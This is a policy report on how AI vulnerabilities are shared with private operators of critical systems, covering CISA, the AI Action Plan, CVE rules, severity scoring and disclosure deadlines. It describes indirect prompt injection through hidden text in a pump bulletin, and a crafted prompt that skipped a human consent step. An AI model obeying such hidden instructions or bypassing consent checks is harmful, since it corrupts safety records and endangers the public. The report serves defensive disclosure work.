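# How known AI vulnerabilities reach private operators of critical systems: channels, incentives and gaps

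## What is shared, and between whom

Banks, hospitals, power companies and water suppliers use AI systems to answer customers, read scans, forecast demand and plan repairs. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in these systems, and the operator is rarely the first to learn of one. A researcher, the company that built the model or a government laboratory may find it first. The operator, which in the United States is often a private organisation, cannot act until one of them shares what it knows.

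American policy leaves most of this sharing to voluntary cooperation. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that this cooperation rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects firms that share threat information. CNAS also cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 87 percent of executives named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing kind of cyber risk over the past year. The figure reflects executives' concern rather than a count of actual vulnerabilities, and "AI-related" is broad enough to cover two different kinds of vulnerability.

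### Vulnerabilities, incidents and indicators

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that someone can exploit to make the system break a security or safety rule. The weakness may be in the model, its data, the tools it can operate, or the ordinary software around it. For example, a bank's chatbot has a vulnerability if it gives out a customer's balance to anyone who claims, in the right words, to be an auditor.

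An AI-discovered vulnerability is a weakness in any software, usually not an AI system, that someone found with the help of AI. The term "AI vulnerability" refers instead to a weakness in an AI system, however it was found. For example, a model might find, in the code of a file-transfer program that hospitals have used for fifteen years, that an overlong file name lets a stranger run commands on the server. The program contains no AI, and its maker can fix the code and release a new version, as it would if a person had found the flaw.

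The categories overlap when an AI tool finds a flaw in an AI product, and public statements can easily blur them. When the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, in July 2026, The Record quoted the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, describing its subject as "AI discovered" vulnerabilities and their patching. The executive order behind it, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers only to "software vulnerabilities". Both phrases could cover flaws in AI products, but a hospital that hears of a new federal programme for "AI vulnerabilities" could easily expect warnings about its chatbot and instead receive them about its file server.

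An incident is harm that has already happened, such as someone using a bank's chatbot to collect the balances of 3,000 customers. A threat indicator is a sign of an attack, such as the internet address that suspicious questions keep coming from. The bank can block that address the same day without knowing what is wrong with its chatbot. The block stops working when the attacker switches to another address, whereas a repair to the chatbot would still work.

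Congress defines these terms differently. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), which apply to the work of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), an "incident" is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system or its information, so the harm need not have happened yet. The term "cyber threat indicator" also covers information that describes a vulnerability. The bank's lawyer could therefore call a memo about the chatbot an indicator, even though an engineer there would call it a vulnerability report. The lawyer would have a reason to do so, because the 2015 Act protects the sharing of indicators.

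Some AI vulnerabilities don't fit the statute's definition well. Congress defines a security vulnerability as "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. The chatbot that leaks balances fits if its instruction to keep them private counts as a security control. It is less clear whether the definition covers a hospital's advice system that a patient can talk into recommending a dangerous dose, because the system has broken a safety rule but nobody has gained unauthorized access.

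### A water utility and its assistant

In an invented case, a privately owned water utility serves a town of 60,000 people and has two technicians for all its computers. It has bought an AI maintenance assistant, a language model connected to its maintenance records. The assistant reads suppliers' manuals and service bulletins, compares them with the age and condition of the pumps, and writes work orders, which it can also close. A planner is supposed to check each entry but approves them in bulk on busy days.

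The assistant may follow instructions hidden in the documents it reads. For example, a supplier's bulletin on chlorine pumps could include an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI system to mark the next two pump inspections as complete. No human reader would notice the line, but the software would extract it with the rest of the text. The model cannot reliably distinguish text it should summarise from commands it should follow, so it might well close the inspections. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker would not need a password to the utility's network, only a way to alter a document the utility trusts. Nobody has tried this on the utility so far, so it is a vulnerability rather than an incident.

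Four types of party may be involved in what happens next. The finder discovers the weakness, and might be a university researcher who tried the trick on a demonstration copy of the assistant. The developer makes the AI model or AI product. This case has two developers, a small company that sells the assistant and a large AI laboratory that supplies the model inside it, and each may think the other should make the repair. The government agency might be CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the US standards institute NIST that evaluates AI models. The operator is the utility. One organisation can fill more than one role. Developers and agencies can also be finders, since developers test their own products and agencies test other people's. The pump supplier has none of these roles. The attacker would use it to deliver the attack without its knowledge.

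### Known to whom

A vulnerability is known once somebody has made the system misbehave and can explain how, but different parties may learn of it at different times. Suppose a researcher gets a utility's AI assistant to skip a pump inspection. The researcher knows about the vulnerability first-hand, and a few more people learn of it when the company that sells the assistant is told by email. A foreign intelligence service may already have known for a year. The utility that owns the pumps can be the last to find out.

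People can also know about a weakness in general without knowing which systems have it. Security researchers commonly know that language models may follow instructions hidden in documents, and the utility's technicians could read about this in many places. But until somebody publishes it, they cannot look up the fact that their version of the assistant will obey such an instruction and close an inspection. Without that detail, they know to be careful but not what to switch off.

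Suppliers do not always repair known flaws. In a January 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025), President Biden complained that some companies selling software to the government promised to follow good security practices but left "well-known exploitable vulnerabilities" in their products. The complaint concerned software in general rather than AI, and a town's water utility has much less leverage over its suppliers than the federal government does.

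### Why the government can often warn but not repair

A federal agency that learned of the flaw in the assistant could not remove it unless the developer or the utility cooperated. The agency would need the developer's code to change the product, or access to the utility's network to change how the utility uses it. Congress gave CISA tasks that fit these limits. Under the U.S. Code, "asset response" consists of giving technical assistance to affected organisations, working out who else may be exposed to the same weakness, coordination, and guidance. A separate section makes a center within CISA a civilian meeting point for exchanging threat information across sectors.

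The government can do more on its own computers. In its June 2026 order, the White House told CISA to speed up the defence of federal systems by issuing Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey. For "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", CISA is to make security tools and services easier to get, including, where appropriate, advanced AI models. The order bases the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle on "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes the result as a way of coordinating repairs, not ordering them. Regulators in some sectors do have power over the firms they supervise, but when they order a bank to manage its risks, the developer still has to fix the bank's chatbot.

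### The vocabulary of a warning

Warnings about AI systems travel, where they travel at all, largely through arrangements that security specialists built for ordinary software.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is the public reference number of a vulnerability. Scanners and alerts rely on it, so an operator's automated tools will probably miss a flaw that has no number. An advisory is a notice of which products are affected and what users should do, which is often to install a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. If no patch exists, the operator may have to settle for a mitigation, which lowers the risk without removing it. For instance, the utility could stop its assistant from closing inspections.

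An embargo is a period during which those who know of a vulnerability agree not to publish it, usually to give the developer time to prepare a patch. It is part of coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling the developer first and the public later, on an agreed timetable. An ISAC, or information sharing and analysis center, is a membership organization through which firms exchange warnings. Most ISACs serve one sector; Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) gives water, finance and healthcare as examples.

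### What the AI Action Plan recommends

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a 28-page programme with a short passage on the security of the AI that critical infrastructure operators run. According to the text archived in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration expected AI tools to help infrastructure owners, many of them on small budgets, defend themselves, and accepted that the tools would then become targets. The passage makes three recommendations, in which "vulnerabilities" means AI vulnerabilities, not flaws that AI has found in other software.

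One proposal is to set up an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, would lead it, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and it would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across the infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive noted at the time that this would be the first ISAC without a sector of its own, and that layoffs at CISA could make it harder to run. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's own center, IT-ISAC, favors building on existing centers instead. In February 2026 the AI-ISAC was still a "pre-decisional memo", according to a CISA official quoted by Nextgov.

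DHS would also "issue and maintain" guidance for private firms on repairing and responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats. Such guidance is general. It could include sound advice, such as never letting an assistant act on text from an outside document, but the water utility would not normally learn from it that the assistant it has already bought does this.

The remaining recommendation comes closest to what the utility needs, but it is also the most loosely worded. The plan recommends that federal agencies share "known AI vulnerabilities" with private firms "as appropriate", using existing channels for sharing cyber vulnerabilities. Some limit is reasonable, since an agency that announced an unrepaired flaw to every operator in the country would also be announcing it to attackers. But the plan does not say who judges what is appropriate, or by what test, so an agency that shared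 nothing could claim to be following it. Cybersecurity Dive summarised the passage as saying that agencies should "prioritize" such sharing, which is much firmer than the text.

The sharing recommendation covers only what federal agencies know, so it excludes flaws known only to the developer. DHS leads on the AI-ISAC and the guidance, but no agency is assigned to lead the sharing. None of the three recommendations has a deadline, and all are listed as recommended policy actions, which are not binding.

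A later passage, on responding to incidents, recommends that the Department of Defense, DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence "encourage the responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information" while carrying out an earlier order, the White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025). The order gave the heads of the same three bodies until 1 November 2025 to bring AI software vulnerabilities into their agencies' existing procedures for managing vulnerabilities, and to share indicators of compromise (traces left by a break-in) for AI systems. But the clause covers how agencies run their own procedures and coordinate with one another, and does not name private operators as recipients.

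Federal agencies may soon have more vulnerabilities to share. One proposal would also have CAISI look for security vulnerabilities, including backdoors, that come with using adversaries' AI systems in American critical infrastructure. AGORA's text includes a proposed government hackathon to test AI systems for security flaws. If government testers confirmed a flaw, their agency would have to decide whether it was appropriate to tell the operators.

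### The route of a warning

Between the researcher's discovery and a safer water supply lie five steps, and a warning can stop at any of them.

1. Described: the researcher writes down which version of the assistant misbehaves, what kind of hidden text sets it off and what the assistant then does, precisely enough for a stranger to repeat the test.
2. Disclosed: the researcher sends that description to somebody in a position to use it, normally the company that sells the assistant, perhaps also the laboratory behind the model or CISA.
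3. Released: whoever now holds the information decides to let it go further, to everyone or to a chosen few, at once or after an embargo. For a federal agency, this is where "as appropriate" applies.
4. Delivered: an advisory, an ISAC alert or a telephone call reaches the utility, and reaches a person there who knows that the utility runs this assistant.
5. Acted on: a technician installs the patch or, if there is none, takes away the assistant's power to close inspections. Someone should then go and look at the pumps, in case the records already list an inspection that nobody carried out.

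## Describing an AI flaw so that an operator can act on it

A warning helps the water utility only if it names the assistant, the version and the function to switch off. Security specialists have spent about three decades building a system that turns reports of flaws in ordinary software into such warnings. Reports of AI vulnerabilities often enter this system but don't make it to that final stage. Vulnerabilities that AI discovers in ordinary software go through it like any others, though they add to its workload.

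### How a software flaw becomes a record

The hospitals' file-transfer program mishandles overlong file names. Seven things have to happen before a hospital's own tools can detect this flaw.

1. Report: the finder sends the program's maker the version number, the file name that triggers the fault and an account of what happened.
2. Reproduction: an engineer installs the same version, uploads the same file and gets the same result, every time.
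3. CVE identifier: a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised to hand out identifiers, assigns one. Many software makers are CNAs for their own products.
4. Affected versions: the CNA publishes a record listing the versions that have the flaw and, ideally, the version that repairs it.
5. Severity score: somebody rates the flaw, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Answers to set questions, such as whether the attack works over a network and whether it exposes data, produce a number up to 10.
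6. Database entry: the record appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. NIST's analysts may add a score and a machine-readable list of products.
7. Match: the hospital's scanner compares that list with the software on the hospital's machines and flags the server.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, set some deadlines for assigning identifiers to flaws. The CNA closest to the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, the program must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, find another CNA to assign the identifier. A CNA must not assign an identifier to a flaw that it expects to stay secret.

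Some AI vulnerabilities go through this process without trouble. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a database page on prompt injection, includes a flaw in GitLab, a platform where companies store and manage code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, GitLab's term for a discussion of a bug or task. The record gives three ranges of affected versions, ending just before 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The copy in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* also shows the standard product string that scanners match. A company running version 17.7.2 could therefore learn from its scanner that it needed 17.7.4. This works because GitLab has numbered versions and its maker could fix the flaw in a new one.

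### Hosted models change without a new number

The water utility's assistant is a harder case because the large laboratory behind it runs the model on its own servers and can update it without renaming it. A researcher who tricked the assistant in March may find in April that the trick no longer works. The laboratory might have repaired the flaw, or an unrelated update might have temporarily changed the model's behaviour.

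A good report would therefore identify which model was running, and when. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model, since one model may be available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

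The CVE Program can accommodate hosted services to some extent. A record can identify a product by dates as well as versions, and a tag marks products that exist only as hosted services. But a typical scanner inspects the utility's own machines, where the only trace of the assistant may be a web browser.

A laboratory is also under less pressure to issue a CVE identifier at all. The CVE Program recommends one if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier has to act or assess the risk. A laboratory that repairs its model overnight may conclude that its customers don't need to act. In the utility's case that would be wrong, because someone still has to check any pumps whose inspections the assistant closed before the repair.

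### An attack that works one time in fifty

The overlong file name works every time, but a hidden instruction may work only occasionally, because a language model's output is usually partly random. If the instruction works 2 percent of the times the assistant reads it, and an engineer at the vendor tries the attack ten times, the chance of seeing it work at least once is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. The engineer will probably see nothing and may close the report as impossible to reproduce.

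An attacker can keep trying. If the tries are independent, all 100 of them fail with probability 0.98^100, about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or 87 percent.

The tries can be spread across many utilities. If the assistants at a hundred utilities each read the altered bulletin once, the chance that at least one utility's inspections disappear is also 87 percent, although each utility faces a risk of only 2 percent. An agency responsible for all hundred might therefore be unwilling to accept a flaw that a single utility might reasonably accept.

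Now the vendor announces a fix, and its engineer repeats the attack 100 times without a single success. An assistant that nobody had touched would pass this test 13 percent of the time. To find the highest success rate p that the result leaves open at 95 percent confidence, set the chance of 100 failures equal to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percent.

The old rate of 2 percent lies below that bound, so the test cannot show that the flaw is gone. It would take 149 failures in a row to bring the bound just under 2 percent, and about 3,000 to bring it under 0.1 percent. Even then, the result would hold only for the model as it was that day and for that wording of the instruction, which an attacker can change.

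A report of an AI flaw should give the number of attempts and successes, and so should any claim that the flaw has been fixed. Organisers tried something like this at the hacking conference DEF CON 32. Longpre and colleagues report that participants prepared statistically valid reports of model flaws and an independent panel settled disputes. The event showed that outsiders can meet such a standard when they have a platform and a definition of what counts, but a researcher writing to a small vendor's support address will have neither.

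### One trick, several developers

The same hidden sentence may fool models from several laboratories. Longpre and colleagues call such weaknesses universal flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports of them to competitors. To inform every affected laboratory, a finder has to submit a different form to each.

CVE identifiers would not necessarily reconnect these reports. Under the CVE Program's rules, products that are vulnerable because of shared code get one identifier, and products that do not share the code should get separate ones. Two laboratories' models may have no code in common. If both flaws qualified for identifiers, a bank with a chatbot built on one model and a fraud checker built on the other could receive two identifiers and no indication that the same attack works on both.

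A different rule covers a product that is vulnerable because it uses another product, as the assistant uses the laboratory's model. If there is a secure way to use the model, each assistant that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier; otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. For prompt injection, specialists could argue for either. No current model reliably ignores instructions in the text it reads, which suggests a single identifier for the model. But a vendor can build an assistant that reads bulletins and cannot close inspections, which suggests a separate identifier for each assistant that can close them. When a CNA is unsure, the program recommends separate identifiers. That would suit the utility, which knows the name of its assistant but may not know which model it uses.

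### Repairs that only lower the odds

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign a CVE ID to a flaw that has no fix. If a fix is incomplete, the CVE Program lets the CNA keep the old ID or treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability. Both options suit flaws that can be fully removed. If the vendor retrains the assistant and the hidden instruction now works once in 500 tries instead of once in 50, the record still has to list the new version as either affected or fixed.

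Either entry would mislead the utility. If the vendor marks the new version as fixed, the scanner stops raising the alarm and the technicians may let the assistant close inspections again. If the vendor marks every version as affected, the scanner keeps raising the alarm even after an update, so the technicians have no reason to install one that makes the attack ten times less likely to work. The two success rates and a mitigation, such as requiring a person to close each inspection, would serve them better.

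### Which AI flaws qualify for a CVE identifier

The CVE Program forbids CNAs to accept or refuse a flaw solely because the product uses AI. They must apply the general definition, under which a vulnerability is an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also mentions behaviour that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Behaviour with no effect on security should not count as a vulnerability.

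More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. According to CVE Board minutes (2025), an AI working group was drafting a document in January 2025. By October the group had a draft playbook on when AI flaws should receive identifiers, and the Board was discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models.

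NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the same view much further. The company argues that a model tricked by a clever prompt is still doing what its training made it do, and that the fault lies with the application that exposed it without access controls or filters. On this view, a CVE for the model would only restate that all models are open to a known kind of attack. NVIDIA also develops models, so it would benefit from a rule that kept CVEs from being assigned to them. The argument is convincing where the application's maker can add the missing control, but less so where only the laboratory that developed the model can make the attack rarer.

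Prompt injection that leaks data is the clearest of three test cases. Confidential information has leaked through a named product, and the GitLab record shows that a CNA will assign such a flaw a CVE number. The flaw in the utility's assistant should qualify on similar grounds, since false entries in the maintenance records damage their integrity. A 2026 record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* is even closer to the utility's case. It describes a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents, where a crafted prompt could bypass the human consent step and run code on the agent's computer. The remedy was to install version 0.8.5.

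CNAs must also state the type of weakness, and the utility's flaw, which exposes its pumps to indirect prompt injection, is hard to classify. The organisation MITRE keeps the standard list of types, which now has an entry for prompts built so that the model cannot tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. According to the guidance that CIRCL reproduces with this entry, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking may have other root causes and so belong under other entries.

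A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules. If one got the hospital's advice system to give the dangerous dose, without any breach, the hospital might think this far worse than a leaked discussion of a software bug. Yet the CVE Program advises against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, and filters for harmful text are inherently imperfect. It makes exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective or have a specific fault, such as a filter that skips any message over 10,000 characters. The security company Zafran reports that the working group also leaned early on towards giving no identifier for bypassing detection in general, but possibly giving one where personal data leaks.

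Still, it is uncertain whether a jailbreak will get a CVE number. If the developer calls the flaw a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, and a CNA that cannot decide should lean towards assigning a number. But the developer usually decides first, and it has good grounds to refuse a number if the jailbreak produced a dangerous answer but no breach.

In one form of data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to a model's training data so that the model misreads any scan with a certain mark in the corner. NVIDIA accepts this as the only case where a model may warrant its own identifier, because the damage is in a particular file that users can recognise and replace. A hospital that had downloaded the model would have a specific file to look for. The CVE Program also allows, but does not require, an identifier for a product that someone has tampered with to make it malicious.

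The case for assigning an identifier weakens as the product becomes harder to name. If someone has poisoned a public collection of scans, a CNA still needs to list at least one product, though it may give that product's status as "unknown" while somebody checks. If a bank trains a fraud model on poisoned data only for its own use, the program recommends against assigning an identifier, because the model was never publicly available.

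Counts of AI entries on the CVE list should therefore be read with care. The security company Expel was tracking over 1,250 CVEs in AI products, while Longpre and colleagues mention only two related to machine learning, a count that leaves out both GitLab and Amazon. The counts differ partly because they include different things. An AI product can have an ordinary bug in its login page, so Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorts records into attacks on the AI itself, flaws in its supply chain and flaws unrelated to AI.

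### Scoring how bad it is

Even when a flaw has an identifier, an operator with two technicians needs to know whether to act today. CVSS doesn't record how often an attack succeeds. Its closest metric is attack complexity, which is rated low or high. The GitLab flaw scored 6.4 (medium), with high attack complexity and high impact on confidentiality.

Different methods of rating severity also disagree. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, scored the same threats with CVSS and with the rating method of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP's method usually gave the higher severity, and it rated six threats critical while CVSS rated none critical. Many kinds of jailbreak received identical scores, which gives an operator little help in deciding which to deal with first.

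OWASP has since developed a method for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) introduced the current draft in March. According to the security company Spektion, the method combines a flaw's CVSS score with a score for the agent, a multiplier for the threat and a factor for mitigations already in place. The agent's score is based on ten "amplification factors". The result is meant to reflect what the agent can do in its setting, so a flaw should be rated more severe in an assistant that can close inspections than in one that can only read about them.

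That is the right question for an operator, but the answer depends on facts that only the operator has, so a public score cannot include them. OWASP also cautions that ratings of low, medium and high are ordinal. They rank risks without showing that one is twice another, so arithmetic on them can look more exact than the judgments behind it. In mid-2026, Spektion described AIVSS as early-stage and CVSS as still the primary way to rate a CVE.

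### What NIST no longer analyses

NIST tried to analyse every CVE until 15 April 2026, when it abandoned that goal (NIST, 2026). Submissions had risen 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

NIST now prioritises flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (MeriTalk, 2026) and flaws in critical software or software that the federal government uses (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). It still lists other flaws, but labels them "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one, and set aside the unanalysed records from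 before March 2026. Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis, which it will carry out as resources allow.

The change applies to all software, but it especially affects the water utility. A small company's maintenance assistant may have no federal users, may fall outside the definition of critical software, and will not be in CISA's catalogue until someone has attacked it. In that case, the record of a flaw in the assistant would contain only whatever score and product details the CNA had entered. The effect depends on the operator's scanner. Tenable says its scanner does not rely on the NVD for scores or checks. An operator whose scanner does rely on the NVD could be running software with a flaw that has a published CVE number and never see an alert.

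At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants said AI-discovered vulnerabilities were adding work at every stage, from checking reports to assigning identifiers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would give leading AI companies a role in assigning identifiers to the vulnerabilities their systems find. The pilot is about flaws that AI discovers, so a company could take part without publishing anything about weaknesses in its own models.

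### Forms and databases made for AI

Because many AI flaws fit the CVE system badly, several groups have built their own systems. FLARE-AI draws on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on flaw disclosure by outsiders, written by some of the same researchers. Following that paper, FLARE-AI accepts any flaw, whether or not it involves an attacker or has caused harm. A jailbreak that yields a dangerous dose would count.

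The existing forms vary widely in what they accept and how much information they call for, as a selection from the survey by Longpre and colleagues shows.

| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 |
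| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | 6 | 13–19 |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw or incident in any system | 6 | 17–30 |

Short forms bring in more reports, but reports made on long forms are easier to act on. FLARE-AI is designed to achieve both. Early questions cover whether harm has occurred and whether someone could exploit the flaw on purpose, and the finder then sees only the questions that apply. Required fields cover the basics, such as which system is at fault and what went wrong. Optional fields cover steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence, a session number that lets the developer find its own logs, and plans for publication. The software then produces a machine-readable file that the finder can send to several developers, agencies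 and databases at once.

Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no channel for disclosing vulnerabilities. Only 18 percent explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents.

Public databases of AI vulnerabilities are small. The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, gives each entry an identifier and a short description, and sorts entries by its own taxonomy. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and notes that AVID covers weaknesses from a system's development rather than from its use. An operator would probably not find its own product there. Another route is the CVE system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has become a CNA as part of its work on AI agents,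 though TechInformed describes its initial scope as narrow.

FLARE-AI is at an earlier stage. It has a public demonstration site, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Security researchers tested prototypes by filing flaws they had already found, but its designers have not yet measured whether it brings in more reports or speeds up repairs. They have also postponed work on flaws that spread from one company's model into products that connect to it. The water utility's assistant is such a product, so a report that named only the model could reach the laboratory but not the small company that sold the assistant.

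## Disclosure norms and the timing of publication

Security researchers developed their customs for whom to tell about a flaw, and when, while working on ordinary software. The usual disclosure deadlines therefore apply mostly to flaws in code, including the many that AI now discovers. Developers handle AI vulnerabilities less consistently, and often keep reports about a model's behaviour outside the security process.

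### From private report to public advisory

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds the file-name flaw in the hospitals' file-transfer program first reports it privately to the maker. The maker acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and works on a patch while both sides observe an embargo. Once the maker releases the patch with an advisory, the finder can publish the details. If the maker ignores the report or keeps delaying the patch, the finder publishes anyway on a date both knew from the start, because without a deadline the maker could take as long as it liked.

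A finder who gets no answer can turn to a coordinator, such as CISA or the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, except in unusual circumstances. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known deadline. Two international standards describe how developers should handle reports. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair in between. Neither sets a deadline for making a flaw public.

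The American government restated these customs in July 2026 in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), co-written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies. The guidance recommends that suppliers acknowledge a report within, for example, two to three business days, and publish advisories that anyone can read without logging in. It advises against non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, meaning repairs made without an advisory or a CVE identifier. It lets the supplier and the researcher decide the length of the embargo. The guidance is voluntary and does not mention AI, but its audience includes "online service providers", which would cover a laboratory that hosts a model.

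### Publishing at once, or never

Some researchers have long preferred full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw immediately. Their best argument is that attackers may already know about it. A hospital that learns today of a flaw in one of its servers can disconnect the server today, whereas under a 90-day embargo it runs the server for up to three months without knowing about the risk.

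AI has strengthened this argument. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the programming language Go, argues that maintainers used to owe researchers a prompt answer because researchers offered rare insight and kept it confidential. Now anyone can run a language model that finds the same flaws, so confidentiality protects users much less. Valsorda concludes that maintainers should concentrate on sorting real flaws from false ones and fixing the real ones fast, but does not call for publishing everything.

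The case for never publishing a flaw is strongest when operators cannot patch it quickly. A controller in a pumping station may run for years between updates, so an advisory would help attackers immediately but the utility only at its next shutdown. Even a patch reveals the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new. If very few people could find the flaw, not publishing might be safest.

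The trouble is that silence also removes the developer's reason to hurry. The PHP Foundation supports PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. According to Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, the foundation found a critical flaw in PHP in 2024, but the repair stalled for months. The flaw was still there in August 2026, when outsiders reported it. (A government that keeps a flaw for its own use has other reasons for silence, which belong with its decisions on release.)

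### Deadlines are getting shorter

Project Zero and Anthropic, two prominent finders of software vulnerabilities, shortened their disclosure deadlines within four days of each other in November 2026. Since 2021, Project Zero had given developers 90 days to produce a patch and users another 30 days to install it. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero had dropped the extra 30 days and would shorten the 90-day period in stages. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) then shortened the deadlines for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software.

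| Finder | Deadline in late 2026 | Announced change | Wait after a patch before full details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | None |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 45 days, falling to 30 |
| OpenAI | None fixed | None | Not fixed |

Both organisations argue that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the embargo. They disagree about whether to withhold the details once a patch is out. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic will generally withhold them for 30 days. That probably does little against a skilled attacker with a good model, but it may slow down one who relies on published details, and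 a hospital that patches once a month would benefit.

Anthropic gives developers less time for more severe flaws. Project Zero uses the same deadline for every flaw it reports, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely an attacker is to find it.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if a developer is making progress and sets a seven-day deadline if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. For software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the vendor. The programs that a water utility depends on most may therefore have the longest embargoes.

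A deadline also matters less if the finder doesn't keep to it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. In June, the security company VulnCheck had pointed out that ten findings were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. In November, Anthropic acknowledged a backlog of overdue serious flaws and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Publishing them all on time would have helped attackers target projects that were probably overwhelmed, but developers who see deadlines pass without consequence have less reason to meet the next one.

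Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes a vulnerability only with the developer's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the developer has not acted diligently. It may also inform CISA or similar bodies, and this could get a warning to operators without a public announcement.

### What a deadline is worth

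The economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled the choice of when to publish a flaw in 2008. In their model, a developer pays the full cost of hurrying a patch but bears only part of the losses its users suffer from attacks, so without outside pressure it patches later than would be best for everyone. The threat of publication makes it hurry, but publication before a patch exists exposes every user. The best deadline therefore usually lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. Arora, Telang and two other colleagues tested part of this in 2010, using patch records. Once a flaw was public, the chance that its developer would release a patch on any given day rose nearly two and a half times.

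How long secrecy can last depends on how soon somebody else finds the flaw. Suppose the chance of rediscovery is a constant r per day. The chance that someone rediscovers the flaw during an embargo of T days is then

1 − e^(−rT).

| Length of embargo | r = 0.2% a day | r = 2% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% | 45% |
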